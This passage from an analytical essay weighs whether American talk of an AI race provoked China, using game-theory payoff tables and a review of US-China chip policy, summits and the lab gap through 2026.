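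Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in three steps. They lower the value of a mutual race because it makes catastrophe more likely, and lower the value of racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Then they raise the value of mutual restraint to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, but their numbers, like those of Katzke and Futerman, show how much the required trust can vary.

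| Game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First game above | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Racing alone pays 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | No chance is enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, start | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No chance is enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, end | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |

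Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on its third step, which raises the value of mutual restraint. Before that step, mutual restraint and racing alone are both worth 3, so a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. The added value comes from things like joint safety research and verified agreements, which countries don't get just by declining to race. The argument is therefore stronger as a case for negotiating than as a description of the two countries' current situation.

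In a 2026 post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher who cites Aschenbrenner as an example of the arms-race view calculates how likely catastrophe must be for the game to become a stag hunt. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the probability must exceed 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The post cites estimates of 10% or more from both Amodei and Elon Musk. But the estimates of Chinese and American political leaders matter most here, and these are much harder to know.

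### Would China race anyway?

An obvious reply to the critics is that China would race anyway once it saw what AGI offered. ChatGPT was already famous, and a government doesn't need an American essay to see the value of machines that can do most intellectual work. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern, a critic of racing, imagines that the United States shows off a working AGI and Xi Jinping responds by declaring a national emergency and starting a crash program. In that story, the American achievement sets China racing, and would do so even if nobody had talked about a race beforehand.

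This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only talk could cause a race, but it is less convincing as an argument that talk does no harm. If talk made an inevitable race start three years earlier, researchers would have three fewer years to work on safety and governments would have three fewer years to negotiate.

Staying silent could also have lost the United States its lead, since poorly protected labs would have been easy to steal from. Werner partly accepts this. She believes AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead in it, and she considers securing model weights the most important way to keep the American lead. The government could secure them without announcing a race for world dominance, and better security would threaten China much less than a plan for military supremacy. But Werner also thinks competition with China is essentially the only argument that wins support from both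 American parties. If so, the quieter approach might never get enough funding.

The warnings may also be true. Werner grants that companies could reasonably raise the alarm if China were fully committed to AI and Washington were lagging. She rejected that description in 2024 because Chinese models were about a year behind on public tests, but a country can be fully committed and still be behind.

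Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offered more relevant evidence in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. This would be strange in an all-out race, although it doesn't rule out a secret program.

Even a true warning about AGI can help start a race. People who talk of a race claim both that AGI would let its owner dominate the world and that China is trying to build it first. The first claim could be true and the second false, and a speaker who made only the first could still frighten China into racing.

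### What would a win be for?

Someone who accepts that race talk provokes China could still think it worthwhile if the United States wins. Gwern grants that winning is plausible, since "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing." But in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* he asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two while China rushed to catch up. It could hack or bomb Chinese AI projects, share the technology, or just enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that advocates of racing have chosen among these options, or know why a government would follow their choice.

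He compares their position with that of the Manhattan Project's leaders, who carried on after it became obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. America got the bomb first, which made other countries want one. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed attacking the Soviet Union immediately, which might have preserved the American monopoly but was never going to happen.

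Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a deal from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not go to war to stop the United States from reaching that position. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting U.S. safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

They think one reason such a war might not happen is that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Talk of a race would remove that protection if it convinced Chinese leaders that the threat was real.

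Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an American government would use its lead to work on safety. They point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intended. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States, even if it kept foreign dictators out.

Racing might also use up the safety margin that a lead is meant to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI, or use it for safety work, before the next one arrives. A pause near the end could recover some of this time. The healthy lead makes most sense for a country that has already decided to use it for a pause and can be fairly confident that its rival won't attack during that pause.

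### Self-fulfilling or self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman call a race to superintelligence "self-defeating," which is different from charging that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. They argue that anyone who races for national security is likely to end up less secure. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, a rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. Once finished, a technology able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

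A race could defeat its purpose in these ways even if American talk had not helped start it. Talk could also be self-fulfilling without the race being self-defeating, if it started a race that America then won safely.

The two criticisms can conflict. With the payoffs Katzke and Futerman use, a country should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If leaders saw the dangers that clearly, talk could start a race only by destroying almost all trust between them. The charge that such talk is self-fulfilling is more plausible if leaders find the promise of dominance more convincing than the dangers.

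### What would have to be true

For the charge to hold against Aschenbrenner and others who promoted the race framing around the time of his essay, four things would have to be true:

1. **China was not racing in June 2024.** Otherwise the warning was already true. Competing in chips or commercial AI would not be enough to count as racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing country as one whose decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before anyone else.

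2. **Chinese leaders noticed the talk.** An essay can be famous in San Francisco and Washington without reaching the people who set policy in Beijing. If they did notice such talk, it may have come from Altman, Amodei or American officials, and Aschenbrenner would then bear less of the responsibility.

3. **They changed course because of it.** A new Chinese program that followed the talk could instead be a response to export controls or to the progress of American models. Showing that talk was a cause would require evidence of what the leaders were thinking, such as internal documents or speeches that tied the new policy to American claims about dominance.

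4. **They would not have done so otherwise.** Talk could have been what prompted China to act even if the next impressive American model would have had the same effect a few months later. In that case the talk would have changed when the race began, but not whether there was one.

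## What the United States and China did, January 2025 to December 2026

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had said the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

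R1 is better evidence of a race between companies than of a race between countries, though many Americans took it as proof of the second. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund and the stated aim of building AGI. Aschenbrenner's essay came out a year later, so it can't have given him the idea. Older American talk of a race might have, but ChatGPT, released a few months before DeepSeek was founded, is a much more likely inspiration.

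American policy affected how DeepSeek worked. The company trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 export controls, and Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The shortage gave his engineers a strong reason to look for methods that needed less computing power. Talk of a race affected their work only to the extent that it led to the controls.

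### A complaint in Shanghai and a plan for using AI

Samm Sacks, an American scholar of Chinese technology policy, provides the most direct evidence that American talk of a race reached people in China. She described a Chinese participant at a 2025 event in Shanghai who said that the opening of Trump's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance," had made it harder to advocate for safety.

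This is one way the feedback loop could work without anyone in Beijing ordering a crash program: the people urging caution start losing arguments. But this is a single secondhand remark about the climate of a debate, and it doesn't show that any Chinese policy changed. The words that caused the trouble also came from the White House, not Aschenbrenner.

In August 2025, a month after the Action Plan, China's State Council published its AI+ Initiative. The initiative promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, science, health care and government, and sets targets for the adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not mention AGI. A government that expected the first AGI to settle the balance of power would be unlikely to make adoption rates its headline goal.

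Unlike the AI+ Initiative, the Five-Year Plan that China adopted in March 2026 mentions AGI. The plan is the country's main planning document, but its clause on AGI is cautious and falls well short of a commitment to develop it first.

The journalist Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, collected the views of a dozen specialists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told him that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about," but that Xi Jinping sees it as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan said Americans judge each new result by whether it means AGI is close, while China's leaders have no such conclusion in mind. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' different direction to constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. China can therefore be competing as hard as it can without running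 the race Aschenbrenner described.

### Selling chips to a rival

US policy on chip exports to China changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. That summer it allowed the sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying them. In December 2025 Trump said he would license sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, and that the government would take 25%.

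Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the H200 decision "nuts." A Brookings article replied that looser controls might be right if superintelligence was not imminent, since strict controls could fail anyway and American suppliers would lose the world's largest chip market. The article based this on a claim that AI progress had plateaued, which the models of 2026 have disproved. The argument about timing still explains the policy well, since selling H200s to China would be odd for a government that thought AGI was close.

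China's behavior was just as odd for a country in an all-out race. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, found that the licensed chips were still not moving in September. Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said China was trying to build its own chips and was "probably many years behind."

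Bessent had a political interest in playing down the sales, but the lack of orders is hard to reconcile with a sprint to AGI. If Beijing believed that the next two or three years would decide everything, it would want every H200 it could get. Passing them up makes sense if it is planning for the long term and expects Washington to cut off supplies again. If so, the export controls did spur a Chinese effort, mainly to make chips.

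Chinese companies could still get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

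By late 2026, a Chinese company could buy an H200 with a license but could no longer freely rent a better chip in another country. This combination looks mostly like a compromise between officials who wanted sales and officials who wanted a lead, though it could be defended as a way to earn money from older chips while keeping the newest out of reach. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played down their differences.

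### What the Chinese labs want

The case that China is racing is stronger for its companies than for its government. Liang was still committed to building AGI in May 2026, according to a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another of Thompson's interviewees, pointed out that Moonshot also names AGI as a goal and that other Chinese firms talk to investors about recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). He called himself an outlier for taking this so seriously.

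In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) also reported that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea." The blogger's impression was that Chinese companies had started to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may want what OpenAI wants without expecting the winner to dominate the world.

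Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, found that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to expect a sudden explosion in software. She suggests that each side's expectations reflect what it already has, since China has factories and a shortage of chips, and the United States has the reverse. A country that expects slow progress has less reason to fear losing by a few months.

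Spending is the weakest part of the case for a Chinese sprint. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Apple had committed more than $650 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026, according to The Next Web. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, compared with an average of $130 billion for each of the five American companies. The comparison is rough because Alibaba has since said it would spend more, but even a large correction would not close the gap.

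Commercial rivalry explains most of what the Chinese labs do. Chorzempa said they see themselves as fast followers who can let American labs solve the hard problems of alignment and security, then build on the results. A company seeking customers would follow that strategy even if no American had ever mentioned a race. The strategy also raises a safety concern, because labs that expect others to solve these problems may do little work on them.

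### Slowing down, with an eye on China

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman said OpenAI was slowing its development. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk." Amodei's argument has the same structure as Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead.

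Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Later that month, he told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would again. This is some evidence against the idea that racers can't stop, although a company loses little by slowing down for a few months if its main rivals do the same. Amodei's warning also shows how China could become the reason to speed up again.

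Trump was unmoved, telling reporters in Ireland that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He also wrote it in capitals: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan could describe a contest for either customers or control of the world. Bessent was more specific, and according to Sheehan has said that if America loses AI to China, it is all over, because a Chinese superintelligence could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities. That is close to Aschenbrenner's argument, and Bessent was one of the most powerful officials in an administration that had earlier treated the race mostly as a contest for market share.

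Sheehan accepts that the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, but he doubts that superintelligence would give either a decisive strategic advantage. He said that people who work on nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept. If they are right, winning alone is worth less than Bessent thinks, and restraint should be easier to arrange.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

The United States and China began talking about AI before the calls for a slowdown. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). He told reporters who asked for specifics that he meant the standard guardrails, and the two countries signed no agreement on them.

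Xi came to Washington in September. On the morning of the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the private diplomacy didn't match Trump's public position. Days before the talks, Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

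The summit produced two agreements on AI, which Berkowitz (2026) described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, citing a White House fact sheet. The governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and open a channel for communicating about incidents. It was unclear what kind of incident would call for using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

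The channel's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, which the White House said China had agreed to use. The name therefore doesn't show whether either government was preparing for machines far more capable than people. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent, who had made the most extreme case for winning, also did the most to set it up, so fear of the other side's AI can evidently lead to communication as well as a race.

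China had its own reasons to talk. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests. In July, China had also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Calling for human control lets Beijing look responsible while it competes for influence. The concern may still be sincere, but Xi's speeches alone are weak evidence of that.

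On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to a post by jacquesthibs. The post cautions that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the article does not call for slowing down.

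Aschenbrenner emphasized the phrase. The Chinese article used it to warn about losing control, which is half of his argument, and left out the half about dominating rivals. If American ideas about superintelligence were reaching the Party, the article suggests that the fear of losing control could spread there without the idea of a race. Alternatively, Chinese leaders may believe both halves but publish only the warning about control.

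Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen three days later, on the day the new rule on renting chips took effect. Trump told NBC that they favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Back in Washington, he said they would "do some joint guardrails." Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, reported that Trump offered few actual results.

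Bessent was more definite, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. That would go further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But China's official record, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), posted by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, has no such commitment. It includes one sentence on AI from Xi, in which he says the countries should communicate, prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. It also lists "super intelligence," farm products and energy among the fields in which Trump wanted more cooperation.

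These talks show that the two governments, though competing, are worried enough to keep talking. They did not agree to limit anything either was building. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News after the September summit that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition," which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### How large is the lead?

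In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight (publicly downloadable) model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, which were American. In 2024 Werner had put Chinese models about a year behind, though on different tests.

The figure is an imperfect measure because it comes from benchmark scores and the gap varies by subject. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released. Some of China's progress comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. A lab that depends on distillation can get close to the leader but will struggle to overtake it.

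Even so, a three-month lead leaves little time for safety. In November, Amodei suggested that a lab might wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. A 90-day wait would use up the whole lead that Raschka measured. That lead is also far shorter than the two years in Aschenbrenner's example of a healthy one.

### Aschenbrenner's forecasts about China

Aschenbrenner was right that Chinese AI would become much more competitive than it looked in June 2024. He expected this to happen after the Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI, built enormous clusters and stole American algorithms. Instead, private companies closed most of the gap with far less computing power, while the state concentrated on spreading AI through the economy. He also expected open models to fade as labs stopped publishing their methods, but the strongest open models are now Chinese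 and a few months behind the leaders.

People who reviewed Aschenbrenner's forecasts in 2026 disagreed about how much credit he deserved. Some saw no arms race, only Chinese labs that distilled American models and lacked competitive chips. Others replied that the labs had improved too much for distillation alone to explain, but conceded that there was little sign of a state-led push to build the largest models. The second view fits the record better, and it supports his warning that China could catch up but not his account of how it would do so.

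His forecast about spying is harder to judge. He predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Reviewers that spring knew of no state theft of a leading model's weights. However, a successful spy would leave little public evidence, and distillation gives Chinese labs some of what theft would have given them, at less risk. By November there were spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, but they are unproven and concern a chipmaker, not an AI lab.

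Aschenbrenner has so far been too optimistic about how much China could build. He expected electricity to limit China more than chips would. In 2026 Chinese labs were still renting Nvidia chips in other countries, and Moonshot reportedly feared losing access to them, which suggests that chips were the bottleneck. His argument was about what China could do by the end of the decade, though, so he could still turn out to be right.

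The Project has not happened. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, which Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025. It connects government laboratories, their supercomputers and data to speed up science with AI, but it does not take over the frontier labs or aim to build AGI. Trump said in Shenzhen a year later that he opposed strong regulations to "control and suppress" AI and would not allow them, a position very different from putting the labs under government control. But Aschenbrenner expected the change to come suddenly, in 2027 or 2028, so the absence of a project in December 2026 is only weak evidence against his prediction.
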